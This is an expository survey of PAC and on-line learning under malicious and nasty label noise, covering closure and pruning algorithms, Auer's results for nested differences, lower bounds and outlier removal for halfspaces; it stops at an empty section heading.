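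False negatives now matter too, although closure alone ignores them. Suppose the false example is instead a negative at (3, 9), inside the target. The first layer is correct, but the second has to enclose (3, 9) as well as (5, 5) and (7, 7), so it runs from (3, 5) to (7, 9). It then also contains the positive at (4, 8), which needs a third layer consisting of that single point. The hypothesis wrongly rejects the rest of the area added to the pocket, or 3 percent of all readings.

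### When more data helps, and when the algorithm never stops

The 32 percent figure is high largely because the sample is small. With 1,000 clean examples spread evenly over the square, true negatives would lie close to every edge of the enlarged first layer. The second layer would then nearly fill the first, and by a rough calculation the wrongly accepted border would shrink to about 0.4 percent of readings. For rectangles, then, Total Recall can recover from an isolated false positive that would permanently ruin closure used alone.

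But the algorithm never stops if the false positive is at (14, 14) instead of (18, 18). The first layer then runs from (2, 2) to (14, 14) and contains all four negatives, so the second again runs from (4, 4) to (14, 14). This time the second layer contains the false positive as well as (4, 8), (8, 4) and (10, 10). The closure of these four points is the same square, so the third layer is identical to the second. It contains the same four negatives, so the fourth layer is identical too, and the algorithm keeps flipping the same eight labels. A programmer could detect the loop but would have no hypothesis to return, because no nested difference of rectangles, at any depth, fits these nine examples.

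This failure requires a tie, meaning that the positives and negatives reach exactly the same edges. Ties are common when readings are rounded to whole degrees, and an adversary that knows the sample can create one by repeating a clean positive example with a negative label. The contradictory pair then falls inside every layer. Deleting contradictory pairs would prevent that attack, but not the one at (14, 14), where no point appears twice.

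The algorithm can fail on subspaces even without a repeated point or unlucky rounding. With the false positive at (1, 1, 2.01), the first layer is the whole space, so it contains every negative example. Unless all the negatives lie in one plane through the origin, their closure is also the whole space and contains every positive. Adding clean data makes the loop more likely.

Even when the algorithm does stop, false examples can add many layers. Suppose the gardener's square has 1,000 examples, and 20 of them are false positives spaced along the diagonal beyond (10, 10), with clean negatives in between. The outermost false positive stretches the first layer, the negatives just inside it form the second, the next false positive stretches the third, and so on. Each false example adds two layers, so the algorithm builds 42 layers for a target that has two.

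The corner-counting argument still applies if the adversary fixes its false points in advance, but the number of layers is now 42. The upper bound on the chance of a mistake rises from 0.8 percent to about 17 percent, though the actual error may be lower. More data need not reduce the bound, because at a fixed noise rate, doubling the number of examples also doubles the number of false ones, and the adversary can use each false example to add two layers. To get a guarantee that improves with data, a learner has to stop false points from creating layers, which Auer's pruning algorithm was designed to do.

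## 1993 to 1998: Auer's pruning algorithm

Between 1993 and 1998 Peter Auer, partly with Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, worked out how closure-based learners can recover from false examples. The work began in *on-line learning*, where a learner handles examples one at a time and we count its mistakes. It first covered boxes, then intersection-closed classes in general, and then nested differences, where a false example can do the most damage.

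### Counting mistakes one example at a time

An on-line learner receives a point, predicts its label, sees a label for it, and may then revise its hypothesis. The points can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, rather than being drawn from a distribution D. A guarantee bounds the number of wrong predictions.

This makes malicious noise easy to describe. If the adversary gives a point the same label the target would, the learner has received another legitimate example. Only examples with the wrong label are harmful, so all that matters is the number of them, K.

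In *On-Line Learning of Rectangles in Noisy Environments*, Auer (1993) studied boxes in n dimensions whose coordinates are whole numbers. The learner proposes a box and receives an example that contradicts it, but some fraction of these examples is false. Auer proved that a learner restricted to boxes can find the target after finitely many examples if and only if that fraction is below 1/(n + 1). The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works for fractions below 1/(2n + 1). For the gardener, who measures temperature and humidity, n is 2, so the limits are one third and one fifth.

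A year later, Auer and Cesa-Bianchi (1994), in *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm*, extended the closure algorithm to tolerate false labels for any intersection-closed class. Their version makes at most

m + (d + 1)K

mistakes. Here m is the largest number of mistakes that the ordinary closure algorithm can make on clean data, and d measures the complexity of the class. In the argument below, d is the VC dimension.

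Suppose the gardener rounds both readings to whole numbers from 0 to 20. On clean data, closure makes its first mistake on the first positive point. Every later mistake moves at least one side of the rectangle outwards by at least one unit, and the rectangle can grow by at most 20 units in each of the two dimensions, so m is 41. Since d is 4, each false label adds at most five mistakes. With 20 false labels, the total is at most 141, however many trays the gardener plants.

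### Why one false label costs at most d + 1 mistakes

The following learner satisfies the bound, though it may differ in detail from Auer and Cesa-Bianchi's. It suits classes such as boxes, where any finite set of points fits inside some concept. The learner keeps a store of positive points and predicts "positive" inside their closure. It changes the store only after a mistake:

1. If it predicted "negative" and the label is positive, it adds the point to the store.
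2. If it predicted "positive" and the label is negative, it picks a minimal spanning set of the stored points and discards it, along with the new example.

A minimal spanning set has at most d points, so each discard removes at most d + 1 examples. At least one of these examples is false, because if all the discarded positives were true, their closure would lie inside the target, and so would the new point, making its negative label false.

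There can therefore be at most K discards. The algorithm misclassified every discarded example when it arrived, so the discards account for at most (d + 1)K mistakes. The clean positives that stay in the store account for at most m more, because each lay outside the closure of the clean ones stored before it, and the ordinary closure algorithm would also have misclassified it. Any false positive that stays in the store accounts for one mistake, and the (d + 1)K term already includes d + 1 mistakes for it.

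In this example, the target rectangle runs from (2, 2) to (10, 10), without the mouldy pocket. The gardener sees correctly labelled positives at (2, 2) and (10, 10), then a falsely labelled positive at (18, 18), and the hypothesis grows to span (2, 2) to (18, 18). The gardener then sees a correctly labelled negative at (14, 4). Because (2, 2) and (18, 18) span the hypothesis, the learner discards them along with the negative, leaving only (10, 10) in the store. Ordinary closure would have kept the oversized rectangle permanently. The one false label has led to three mistakes and the loss of a good example, and the learner will have to make more mistakes to find the lower left corner again.

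This is on-line pruning. The learner never finds out which of the discarded examples was false, and it may discard d true ones along with it. The contradiction guarantees that each discard uses up at least one of the adversary's false labels.

The bound also explains a noise rate from Auer's 1993 paper. Suppose a fraction r of the contradicting examples is false. If there are M of them in all, then K = rM, and the bound gives M ≤ m + (d + 1)rM. Solving for M gives

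M ≤ m / (1 − (d + 1)r),

which is finite as long as r is below 1/(d + 1). A box in n dimensions has d = 2n, so this is the limit of 1/(2n + 1) that Auer's polynomial-time algorithm reached. For the gardener, M is at most 82 when a tenth of the examples are false and at most 820 when 19 percent are. The closure method thus falls short of the best possible rate for boxes, although Auer and Cesa-Bianchi report that for several other classes it is fast and tolerates as much noise as any learner could.

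Against a weaker adversary, the bound need not depend on K. In the echo-chamber setting of Dmitriev and colleagues, false labels can only repeat the learner's earlier predictions. The number of mistakes their closure-based learner makes on true labels depends only on the concept class, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer.

### From mistakes to a PAC guarantee

A limit on mistakes does not directly limit a hypothesis's error on new data. Auer and Cesa-Bianchi showed that any algorithm for the noisy on-line model can be efficiently converted into a PAC learner under malicious noise. One standard conversion runs the on-line learner over a long random sample and keeps every hypothesis it uses.

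Let the sample have T examples and the noise rate be η, so that K is about ηT. Before each example arrives, the learner already has a hypothesis, with some true error e. With probability 1 − η the next example is a fresh clean draw, and the hypothesis then gets it wrong with probability e. The chance of a mistake is therefore at least (1 − η)e. If we add this up over all T examples, the total cannot exceed the expected number of mistakes, and so the average error of the hypotheses is at most

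(m/T + (d + 1)η) / (1 − η).

For the gardener's whole-number readings, with 10,000 examples and 1.5 percent noise, this comes to about 8 percent. At least one of the hypotheses must do as well as the average.

The learner can find a good hypothesis by testing them all on a second noisy sample and keeping the one with the fewest disagreements. Kearns and Li choose among the hypotheses from their repeated runs in the same way. In this example there are fewer than 800 to test, because the learner changes its hypothesis only after a mistake. The adversary can bias the test by supplying examples that agree with a bad hypothesis, but it controls only 1.5 percent of the test examples, so the choice adds roughly another 1.5 percentage points to the error.

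For a large sample, the term (d + 1)η dominates. The learner can then tolerate noise of about ε/(d + 1), minus any allowance needed for the final test.

The guarantee weakens as m grows. If the gardener's two instruments read to a hundredth of a unit, m rises from 41 to 4,001, and it takes about a million examples to bring m/T back to its former level. If the readings have unlimited precision, m is infinite and there is no guarantee. Clean data in random order would rarely cause that many mistakes, but the bound must hold for the worst possible order. A learner that works on the whole sample at once avoids this problem.

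### Trimming a box

When at most K of the positive examples are false, the trimming rule for rectangles deletes the K most extreme positives on each side. It works in any number of dimensions. The rule is an example of pruning that has a proof, but it is not Auer's own.

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so the learner deletes at most 2nK points. The argument for the plane applies to each face, so the trimmed box lies inside the target, and the gap between them contains at most 2nK sample points.

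If the gardener has 10,000 positive examples at a noise rate of 1.5 percent, 150 of them are false on average. Setting K = 200 allows for more false examples than the average, and by the tail bound that Kearns and Li use, the chance of exceeding 200 is at most 0.4 percent. The learner then deletes at most 4 × 200 = 800 points. Its rectangle accepts no true negatives and, apart from sampling error, misses at most about 8 percent of true positives.

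Kearns and Li's Theorem 2 implies that no learner that sees only positive examples can guarantee an error below about 4.5 percent here. Much of the difference between the rule's loss and this limit comes from the safety margin in K, which matters less in a larger sample. With a million positive examples, about 15,000 are false, K = 15,500 gives the same protection, and the loss falls to 6.2 percent. In n dimensions, the rule's loss approaches 2nη as the sample grows, while the limit is (2n − 1)η. Trimming is therefore close to the best that a positive-only learner can do, and it requires little computation beyond sorting the points along each axis.

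That result is due as much to positive-only learning as to trimming. In ten dimensions, the same 1.5 percent of noise can make the trimmed box miss 30 percent of the true positives, and the limit for positive-only learning is 28.5 percent. Minimum disagreement also uses the negative examples, and its error gets close to 1.5 percent in any number of dimensions when the search is computationally feasible.

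### What the learner has to know beforehand

The proof works only if the target is a box. If the seeds come up in an L-shaped region of the plane, the trimmed rectangle also covers the missing corner of the L, and neither more data nor more trimming will correct this error.

The algorithm also needs a value for K, and setting it too high has very different effects from setting it too low. If K is 400, the loss can double to 16 percent, even when every example is true. If K is 100 and the adversary puts all 150 false points to the right of the target, 50 of them can survive the trimming. The adversary then controls where the right-hand side of the rectangle goes, and the hypothesis may accept nearly every true negative.

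Diochnos explains that learners often need an upper bound on the noise rate and shows how to estimate one from a separate set of examples. The method is for random label noise, where the errors follow a known pattern. A malicious adversary can behave differently in the separate set than in the training data, so the estimate may not hold.

The gardener can also work backwards from the desired accuracy. Kearns and Li remark that a learner for arbitrary distributions usually does not need a separate noise bound, because learning to within ε is impossible once the noise exceeds ε/(1 + ε). To apply this to trimming, the gardener chooses the largest acceptable loss, say 8 percent, divides it equally among the four sides, and deletes the outermost 2 percent of positives on each side. The guarantee holds as long as false examples make up less than 2 percent of the positives, though the gardener may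 not be able to tell from the data when they exceed that limit.

### Classes without sides

For conjunctions and subspaces, where "furthest out" has no meaning, spanning sets can take its place. Auer and Ortner take a minimal spanning set of the positive points as the outermost *shell*, remove it, take a minimal spanning set of the remaining points as the next shell, and so on. They use the shells to count the errors that closure can make on clean data, and the same reasoning gives a pruning rule.

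If any remaining positives lie outside the target, so does at least one point in the current shell. Otherwise the closure of the shell would lie inside the target, and so would all the remaining points, since they have the same closure. Each deleted shell therefore removes at least one false positive while any remain. After K shells there are none left, and the learner has deleted at most dK points. For a box, d is 2n, so the total is at most 2nK, the same as for trimming.

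One example is the plane on which the third coordinate is the sum of the first two, with a single false positive at (1, 1, 2.01). That point expands the closure to all of three-dimensional space. Every spanning set has to include it, because all the other points lie in the plane. Deleting one shell therefore removes the false point, along with two true ones, without the learner having to identify which point is false. The closure of the remaining points is the plane again, provided that two of them point in different directions.

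### Auer's result for rules with exceptions

*Learning nested differences in the presence of malicious noise* (Auer, 1995) gives an on-line algorithm and a PAC algorithm for nested differences, which Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth's Total Recall algorithm learns from clean data. In the 1997 journal version, Auer describes the PAC algorithm as using a pruning technique and proves the technique correct. The archive of the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity has a copy from 2000.

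The main result is that the noise rate the PAC algorithm tolerates depends only on the VC dimension d of the underlying intersection-closed class, not on that of the target class. Auer's abstracts include this result but not the pruning rule, the formula for the noise rate or the sample size.

The VC dimension of the target class can be much larger than d. For intervals on a line, d is 2. A nested difference of p intervals switches between negative and positive at most 2p times along the line, so it is a union of at most p intervals. Such unions can shatter 2p points but no more. With 50 layers, the target class has a VC dimension of 100, but by Auer's theorem the algorithm tolerates as much noise as it does with two layers.

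Auer calls this surprising in the 1995 abstract, and Total Recall shows why. Each false example can add two layers to its hypothesis, and a mistake in one layer spoils the layers inside it, so one would expect a target with more layers to give the adversary more places to attack.

The obvious repair, trimming every layer separately, makes the tolerable noise rate shrink in inverse proportion to the depth. Suppose the learner builds the hypothesis layer by layer, as Total Recall does, but trims K points from every side of each layer before drawing the box. Each layer then stays inside the true one, by the argument for a single box, but it can also lose 2nK clean examples, and these losses add up across layers. With 100,000 examples in the plane and K = 200, one layer can lose 800 examples and 99 layers can lose most of the sample.

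However, the adversary has only K false examples for the whole sample, so a learner that prepares for all K to appear in every layer is defending against an impossible attack.

### How the depth can drop out

The following method for boxes takes advantage of that. It is again an illustration and not Auer's own rule, but it proves a result of the same kind. Let the target have p layers, c1 to cp, each inside the one before. The learner picks a number t much smaller than K and proceeds as follows:

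1. For each of the 2n sides, delete the t positive examples that lie furthest out.
2. Draw the smallest box around the remaining positives. This is the next layer. If no positives remain, stop.
3. Keep only the examples inside that box, flip their labels, and return to step 1.

As with Total Recall, the finished hypothesis agrees with every example that the learner did not delete. The question is how many it deletes.

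Suppose each layer so far lies inside its corresponding concept, so the latest one lies inside cj. After the flip, every clean positive in that layer belongs to cj+1. If at most t false positives lie beyond each side of cj+1, trimming removes them all, and the new layer lies inside cj+1.

To push the layer out too far, the adversary has to place more than t false examples beyond a single side. The learner then deletes the t outermost points on that side, all of which are false. The new layer is too big, but both it and the layer after it still lie inside the previous layer. The labels have then flipped twice, so the learner is back inside cj with the same labels as before, and the adversary has permanently lost at least t false examples.

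The adversary can therefore do this at most K/t times, and each time it adds two layers. There are at most p rounds that go well, 2K/t rounds that the adversary spoils, and one final round that finds no positives. Each round deletes at most 2nt examples, which makes the total at most

2nt(p + 1) + 4nK.

If the learner sets t = K/(p + 1), the first term becomes 2nK, and the total is 6nK, whatever the depth. Here are the figures for 100,000 examples in the plane with K = 200:

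| Layers in the target | Most examples deleted when trimming K per side | t | Most rounds with t | Most examples deleted when trimming t per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 100 | 6 | 2,400 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 20 | 30 | 2,400 |
| 99 | 80,000 | 2 | 300 | 2,400 |

The lighter trimming is worse for a single box because it lets the adversary spoil a few rounds. With two or more layers it is at least as good, and with 99 layers it reduces the worst case from four fifths of the sample to 2.4 percent.

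Total Recall corresponds to t = 0, so a single false example could add two layers to its hypothesis. In the earlier example with 20 false positives along the diagonal, it built 42 layers for a two-layer target. With t = 10, the adversary could spoil at most two rounds, so the hypothesis would have at most six layers.

The learner needs the depth p as well as K to set t. If it doesn't know p, it can try p = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, limit each attempt to 3(p + 1) rounds, and keep the first hypothesis that requires at most 6nK deletions.

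Since d = 2n for boxes, the hypothesis contradicts at most 3dK examples. In the worst case all of these are clean, so with enough data the error is about 3dη. The learner therefore tolerates a noise rate of about ε/(3d), which no longer depends on the depth p. Deleting t shells in each round, instead of t points on each side, gives the same rate for other intersection-closed classes.

A hypothesis with more layers still takes more examples to learn, although each false example does no more harm than it would with fewer layers. A hypothesis with 300 layers can easily fit the sample by accident, and it takes more data to rule that out. No algorithm can avoid this, because even on clean data the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the VC dimension of the target class.

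### How much of an advance this was

Minimum disagreement already tolerates noise rates up to about ε/4 for any target class, however complex, which is higher than ε/(3d). But for a nested difference of boxes, it would have to search through combinations of p boxes, whose number grows exponentially with p. Building the hypothesis one layer at a time avoids this search.

A fair comparison is with another fast method, such as Kearns and Li's batch conversion, which works for nested differences because Total Recall learns quickly from clean data. The conversion tolerates noise of about (ln s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples needed and grows with the VC dimension of the target class. Ignoring constant factors, for ε = 0.1 and intervals nested 50 deep, s is about 1,000 and the tolerable noise is 0.7 percent, which falls to 0.09 percent at 500 deep. The layered trimming above tolerates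 about 1.7 percent at both depths, since ε/(3d) is 0.1/6.

Servedio wrote in 2025 that it still seems hard in general to improve on the (ln s)/s rate for nontrivial concept classes when the distribution is arbitrary. Auer's theorem improves on it for nested differences that are deep enough, because the conversion's rate falls towards zero as the depth grows, while Auer's does not change. However, the theorem relies on intersection-closed classes having small spanning sets, so it does not cover half-planes, for example.

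Auer's on-line algorithm for nested differences has a mistake bound that is optimal for some concept classes among on-line learners whose hypotheses are nested differences. For these classes, an adversary can force any such learner to make at least that many mistakes. A learner with other kinds of hypotheses, or one for an easier class, might make fewer. According to the 1995 abstract, the amount of noise the algorithm tolerates does not depend on the target's complexity.

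Researchers still cite the 1997 paper, though not always for its pruning. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites it as a study of intersection-closed classes, then applies the ordinary closure algorithm to a problem called learning with improvements. Blanc and colleagues include it in a list of work on malicious and nasty noise. They also prove that any fast learner that tolerates malicious noise under every distribution can be converted into a fast learner for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with an error larger by roughly η.

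## From 1999: adversaries who choose which examples to corrupt

Malicious noise leaves the learner a fair sample of clean examples. In 1999, Bshouty and colleagues introduced nasty noise, which makes the sample unfair by letting the adversary remove the clean examples it least wants the learner to see. These removals create a new difficulty for pruning, because deleting suspect examples can't bring back missing ones.

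### Damage without a single false example

Suppose the gardener has 1,000 records and the adversary may change 20. The adversary finds the 20 positive points nearest the right-hand edge of the true rectangle and overwrites them with copies of other correct records. Every record in the sample is now true, so a perfect pruning rule, which deletes all false records and nothing else, would delete nothing. The smallest rectangle around the positives stops short of the true edge and misses about 2 percent of readings.

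A malicious adversary with the same noise rate can't do this. If the 20 records are picked at random, on average fewer than one comes from the group near the edge.

Rules with exceptions are even more fragile. If only 15 of the 1,000 trays fall in the mouldy pocket, a nasty adversary can remove them all. Total Recall then learns a rectangle with no exception, and the data contain no sign that one existed.

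If an adversary only removes k examples and the rest are true, any concept that fits the rest contradicts at most those k. With enough data, its error is therefore at most about η. A nasty adversary can cause twice that error because it also adds false examples.

### Why the limit on error is 2η

Bshouty and colleagues proved that, for any nontrivial class, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise if its hypothesis gives each point a fixed label. Blanc outlines the proof, which again uses two targets that produce the same data.

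Suppose the noise rate is 5 percent, and a tenth of the gardener's trays stand on one heated bench and all give the same reading. Two candidate rectangles differ only in whether they contain that reading. For each tray on the bench, the adversary tosses a fair coin and flips the label if it lands heads. On average it changes 50 labels in 1,000, and the number of changes follows the binomial distribution that the model requires. About half the labels from the bench are now positive and half negative, whichever rectangle is correct, so the learner can't use them to choose between the two. If it gives the bench the wrong label, it misclassifies 10 percent of all trays.

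At the same noise rate, a malicious adversary controls 50 records chosen by chance, and only about five of them come from the bench. The bench's other 95 records keep their correct labels, and the adversary can add at most 50 false ones. For a tie, the bench would have to hold only about 5.3 percent of the trays, which is the older limit of η/(1 − η). The nasty adversary does better because each change removes a true label and adds a false one.

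Minimum disagreement reaches the limit. If the adversary changes k examples, the chosen hypothesis disagrees with at most k examples in the corrupted sample, as under malicious noise. Undoing the changes adds at most k disagreements, so the hypothesis disagrees with at most 2k of the original clean examples. Bshouty and colleagues showed that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned to any error ε above 2η from a number of examples polynomial in 1/(ε − 2η) and the usual parameters. Finding the hypothesis may be slow, but they also found fast learners for a fairly wide family of classes.

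Hypotheses that toss a coin can do better here as well. The algorithm that Blanc designed for malicious noise has an error of about 1.5η under nasty noise, and no learner that must work under every distribution can improve on that. A learner that knows D can reach η. A large enough set of clean, unlabelled readings can replace a full description of D, because it shows how often each reading ought to occur, which a nasty adversary can otherwise disguise. At 5 percent noise, the best guaranteed errors are thus 10 percent with fixed labels, 7.5 percent with coins, and 5 percent with coins and knowledge of D. Blanc leaves open whether a fast learner can achieve the last of these, even when minimum disagreement is easy to compute.

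### The same flipped labels, chosen or granted by chance

The adversary in the tests only flipped labels. Diochnos gives another example of how much the error depends on who picks the labels to flip. In the class it uses, the label depends only on how many variables are true, and minimum disagreement is a majority vote among examples with the same count. Every combination of values is equally likely. If there are many variables, each count has a small probability, so the adversary can pick a set of counts whose total probability is just over ε. It then flips slightly more than half the labels for each, and the vote gets every chosen count wrong. To push the error above 10 percent, the adversary needs to flip only a little over 5 percent of the labels.

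Suppose instead that the labels the adversary may flip are selected at random, and the adversary decides only whether to flip each one. Minimum disagreement can then reach any accuracy, given enough data, at any noise rate below one half. Diochnos's proof, which follows Robert Sloan, starts from the case where the adversary flips every label it is allowed to. This is ordinary random label noise, under which the target has fewer contradictions with the data than any bad hypothesis. Each time the adversary leaves a label alone instead, the target has one fewer contradiction and a bad hypothesis has at most one fewer, so the target's lead never shrinks.

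### Learners that work under every distribution

Since minimum disagreement copes with both malicious and nasty noise, any large difference between them must concern fast algorithms. Blanc and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the learner has to work under every distribution. If it does, their conversion from malicious to nasty noise, mentioned earlier, turns an error of ε into one of about

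ε(1 − η) + η.

The proof treats each nasty replacement as a removal followed by an addition. Suppose first that the adversary must choose its changes before the sample is drawn. It removes a share η of the probability from D and adds false examples with the same total probability. What remains of D is a distribution D′ of clean examples. A learner that works under every distribution also works under D′, with the added examples acting as malicious noise, so its error on D′ is at most ε. It may always be wrong on the part the adversary removed, which gives the formula.

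The trimming rule for rectangles showed the same kind of increase, from 12 to 15 percent. For the layered trimming of nested differences, the error is about 3dη under malicious noise and, by the theorem, about (3d + 1)η under nasty noise, regardless of the target's depth.

A nasty adversary sees the sample before it acts. The converted learner therefore collects a much larger sample and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it, which the adversary can't predict. Blanc and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that this removes nearly all the advantage of seeing the data. If the original learner needs n examples, the larger sample grows in proportion to n⁴, a factor of a trillion for n = 1,000. The result settles which classes are learnable in polynomial time, but the method is hardly practical.

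Making the learner reliable was also harder than expected. On clean data, a learner that succeeds half the time can run on several separate batches and then use another batch to pick the best hypothesis. A nasty adversary sees every batch, including the one used for testing, and can coordinate its changes across them. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the usual procedure fails and prove that a different one works. Kearns and Li's conversion, which relies on getting a batch with no false examples, is similarly vulnerable because a nasty adversary could put one false example in every batch. The new theorem still yields a comparable result for nasty noise.

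The added error of about η is unavoidable. Adding it to the optimal error for malicious noise with coin tosses, ½ · η/(1 − η), gives about 1.5η, which Blanc proved is the best possible.

### When the distribution is fixed

The argument fails for a learner designed to work under only one distribution D, because D′ is a different distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that for any number r, there is a concept class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51 percent accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

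In the constructed class, the instances fall into two parts. On the "value side", the labels look random to any fast algorithm that lacks a secret key. On the "key side", the labels spell out a long string of bits from which the learner can work out the key. Each bit is repeated across many instances. The string comes from an error-correcting code, so a learner can narrow it down to a few candidates even if many bits are unreadable. The string is also mostly zeros.

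A malicious adversary can add records that give the wrong value for a bit, but it can't remove the clean ones. The learner therefore sees both values and treats the bit as unreadable. It then uses the remaining bits to make a short list of possible strings, and tests the resulting keys on the value side.

A nasty adversary changes every 1 in the string to a 0. There are few 1s, so this corrupts only a small share of the sample, and every target in the class then shows the same string of zeros. The learner can get nothing about the key from the string, and the value side looks random. With unlimited time, it could still try every key and keep the one with the fewest disagreements, so the sample still contains the information, but a learner with limited time can't extract it.

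This is consistent with the result for learners that work under every distribution, because some distributions never produce an instance from the key side, and under those no fast algorithm can learn the class even from clean data.

### What a contradictory pair reveals

The learner in that construction gets its advantage from contradictory pairs, (x, +) and (x, −), which under malicious noise show where the adversary has corrupted the data. The algorithms mentioned earlier, whose output stays the same when such a pair is added, do not use this information. Blanc and colleagues call them ICE algorithms, for "ignore contradictory examples".

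Minimum disagreement is one example, provided it breaks ties consistently. Every hypothesis disagrees with exactly one member of a contradictory pair, so adding the pair raises every disagreement count by one and leaves the ranking unchanged. Algorithms that rely only on averages of the form g(x)·y, with labels written as +1 and −1, also qualify, because the pair's two terms cancel. The closure algorithm does not qualify, because a contradictory pair outside its hypothesis enlarges the hypothesis.

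For ICE algorithms, the large gap disappears. If a fast ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η under some fixed distribution, there is a fast learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 under the same distribution, with almost the same error. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by corrupting twice as many examples. Suppose the nasty adversary replaces ten clean examples with ten false ones. The malicious adversary adds the same ten false examples, plus copies of the ten clean examples with the opposite labels. An ICE algorithm ignores the ten contradictory pairs, so it learns the same thing in both cases.

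That factor of two can't be improved, again assuming that one-way functions exist. The proof uses another class with a key side and a value side. Suppose 250 examples in a sample of 10,000 come from the key side. With nasty noise at 1.5 percent, the adversary can change about 150 examples, and it needs only 125 to make half the key side contradict the other half, so the key is lost. With malicious noise at 2 percent, the adversary can add about 200 false examples, but the examples they replace are picked at random. About 245 of the 250 clean key-side examples therefore remain, and the true labels keep a majority overall.

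The adversary could concentrate its examples so that they narrowly outnumber the correct ones on most bits of the string, which would defeat a learner that takes the majority for each bit. Blanc and colleagues' learner instead guesses each bit at random, favouring the value with more examples behind it. Where the adversary has only a narrow majority, the guess is wrong little more than half the time, so enough guesses are right for the code to recover a short list of keys.

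Pruning both members of a contradictory pair can discard useful information, even though it seems safe. Suppose a clean example appears once, and a malicious adversary adds two copies of it with the wrong label. A rule that deletes contradictory pairs leaves one false copy and removes the evidence that the point's label was in dispute. In the class with the arbitrarily large gap, a fast learner that uses this evidence tolerates more malicious noise than any fast ICE algorithm can. A cleaning step that removes such pairs should therefore at least record where they were.

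It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The class was built for the proof, and Blanc and colleagues ask whether ignoring contradictions is a handicap for any natural class. A nasty adversary can also avoid leaving a contradiction by overwriting the clean copy.

### An adversary who can only delete

Removal can also be studied on its own. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) let the learner assume that D belongs to a restricted family of distributions, and they ignore running time. They first consider added examples, and show that any class learnable from clean data under such a family is also learnable with malicious noise at any rate below ε/(1 + ε), the limit that Kearns and Li found.

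Their method prunes by brute force. It takes a sample without its labels and tries every way of deleting slightly more than a fraction η of it. For each remaining subset, it runs the clean-data learner on every labelling that the concept class allows. At least one subset is almost certainly clean, and one of its labellings is correct, so the results include a good hypothesis. The method then picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels in a second, labelled sample. With 20 examples and two deletions, there are 190 subsets with up to 262,144 labellings each, which means up to about 50 million runs.

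No comparable result holds when the adversary removes examples. Hopkins and colleagues prove that for every δ > 0, there is a class and a family of distributions that can be learned from clean data but not if an adversary may remove a fraction δ of the sample. Here δ is the fraction removed, not the learner's probability of failure. The proposition does not establish that rectangles or conjunctions are among these classes.

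If two concepts in a class differ only in a rare region, some loss is inevitable because the adversary can delete every example from that region. For a class of finite VC dimension, this loss is at most about δ under any distribution, by the earlier counting argument. This bound may not hold for a learner that relies on an assumption about D, because the remaining examples can look like a sample from a distribution that violates the assumption.

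## From 2009: removing outliers to learn linear classifiers

A *halfspace*, or linear classifier, labels a point positive if a weighted sum of its coordinates, w1x1 + … + wnxn, exceeds a threshold θ, and negative otherwise. For the gardener, "seeds come up when twice the temperature plus the humidity is above 50" is a halfspace, and its boundary is a straight line. In n dimensions the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the weight vector w = (w1, …, wn). The boundary passes through the origin if θ is zero.

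Auer's theorem doesn't cover halfspaces, but one of the ideas behind it applies to them too. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) describes a method of Kannan's that repeatedly finds a group of n + 1 examples containing a false one and deletes the whole group. Each deletion removes at least one false example and up to n true ones, like the discards of the on-line closure learner. The method tolerates malicious noise of about ε/n, as does Kearns and Li's method of training on many small batches. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000 dimensions, that is a noise rate of about 0.01 percent.

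A fast learner that has to work under every distribution probably can't do much better. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) cites a 2016 result by Daniely that, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, any constant rate of malicious noise, however small, can keep every such learner barely better than guessing when there are many dimensions. Work since 2009 has therefore assumed that the clean points come from a known kind of distribution. The learner then also knows roughly what clean data should look like, so a pruning rule can check the training data against that.

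### Twenty points that pull the same way

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and the clean points are spread evenly in all directions. A simple way to find w is to multiply each point by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. This reflects the negative points through the origin, so every clean point ends up on the positive side. Their average lies in the direction of w because their components perpendicular to w cancel out.

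Suppose the sample has 1,000 points with variance 1 in every direction, and 2 percent of them are false. The adversary does the most damage if its 20 points all pull the average the same way, so it chooses points that, after reflection, all lie at the same distance in one sideways direction. The table gives the results, where variance means the average squared distance from the origin along that direction. The last column assumes the clean points follow a normal distribution.

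| Distance of the 20 false points | Variance in that direction | Shift in the average | Error of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 100 | 201 | 2.00 | 38% |

At distance 10, the false points raise the variance to about 3. A thousand clean points in a few dimensions would almost never vary that much, so the learner can detect a problem in this direction and delete the points furthest out along it. At distance 1, the false points don't change the variance, so no variance test can find them, but they shift the average by only 0.02.

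The test works because the variance grows with the square of the distance, while the harm grows only in proportion to the distance. If a share η of the sample is false and adds V to the variance in some direction, it can shift the average in that direction by at most √(ηV). When the learner accepts variances up to 2, the false points can add only about 1, so the 20 points can shift the average by at most √0.02, or about 0.14. The row for distance 7 is therefore close to the worst case that can pass this test.

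The simpler method of deleting the points furthest from the origin doesn't work in high dimensions. A clean point in 400 dimensions typically lies about 20 from the origin, so a false point can lie 10 out in the chosen direction and still have an ordinary length. Checking each point for an extreme value in some direction doesn't work either, because every clean point is extreme in the direction in which it lies. The variance in a direction is large only when many points are extreme in that same direction.

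The sample also has to be much larger than the number of dimensions. With 1,000 clean normal points in ten dimensions, the greatest variance in any direction is usually about 1.2. In 400 dimensions it is about 2.7, just by chance, so an attack that raises the variance to 3 would hardly stand out.

### The 2009 algorithm

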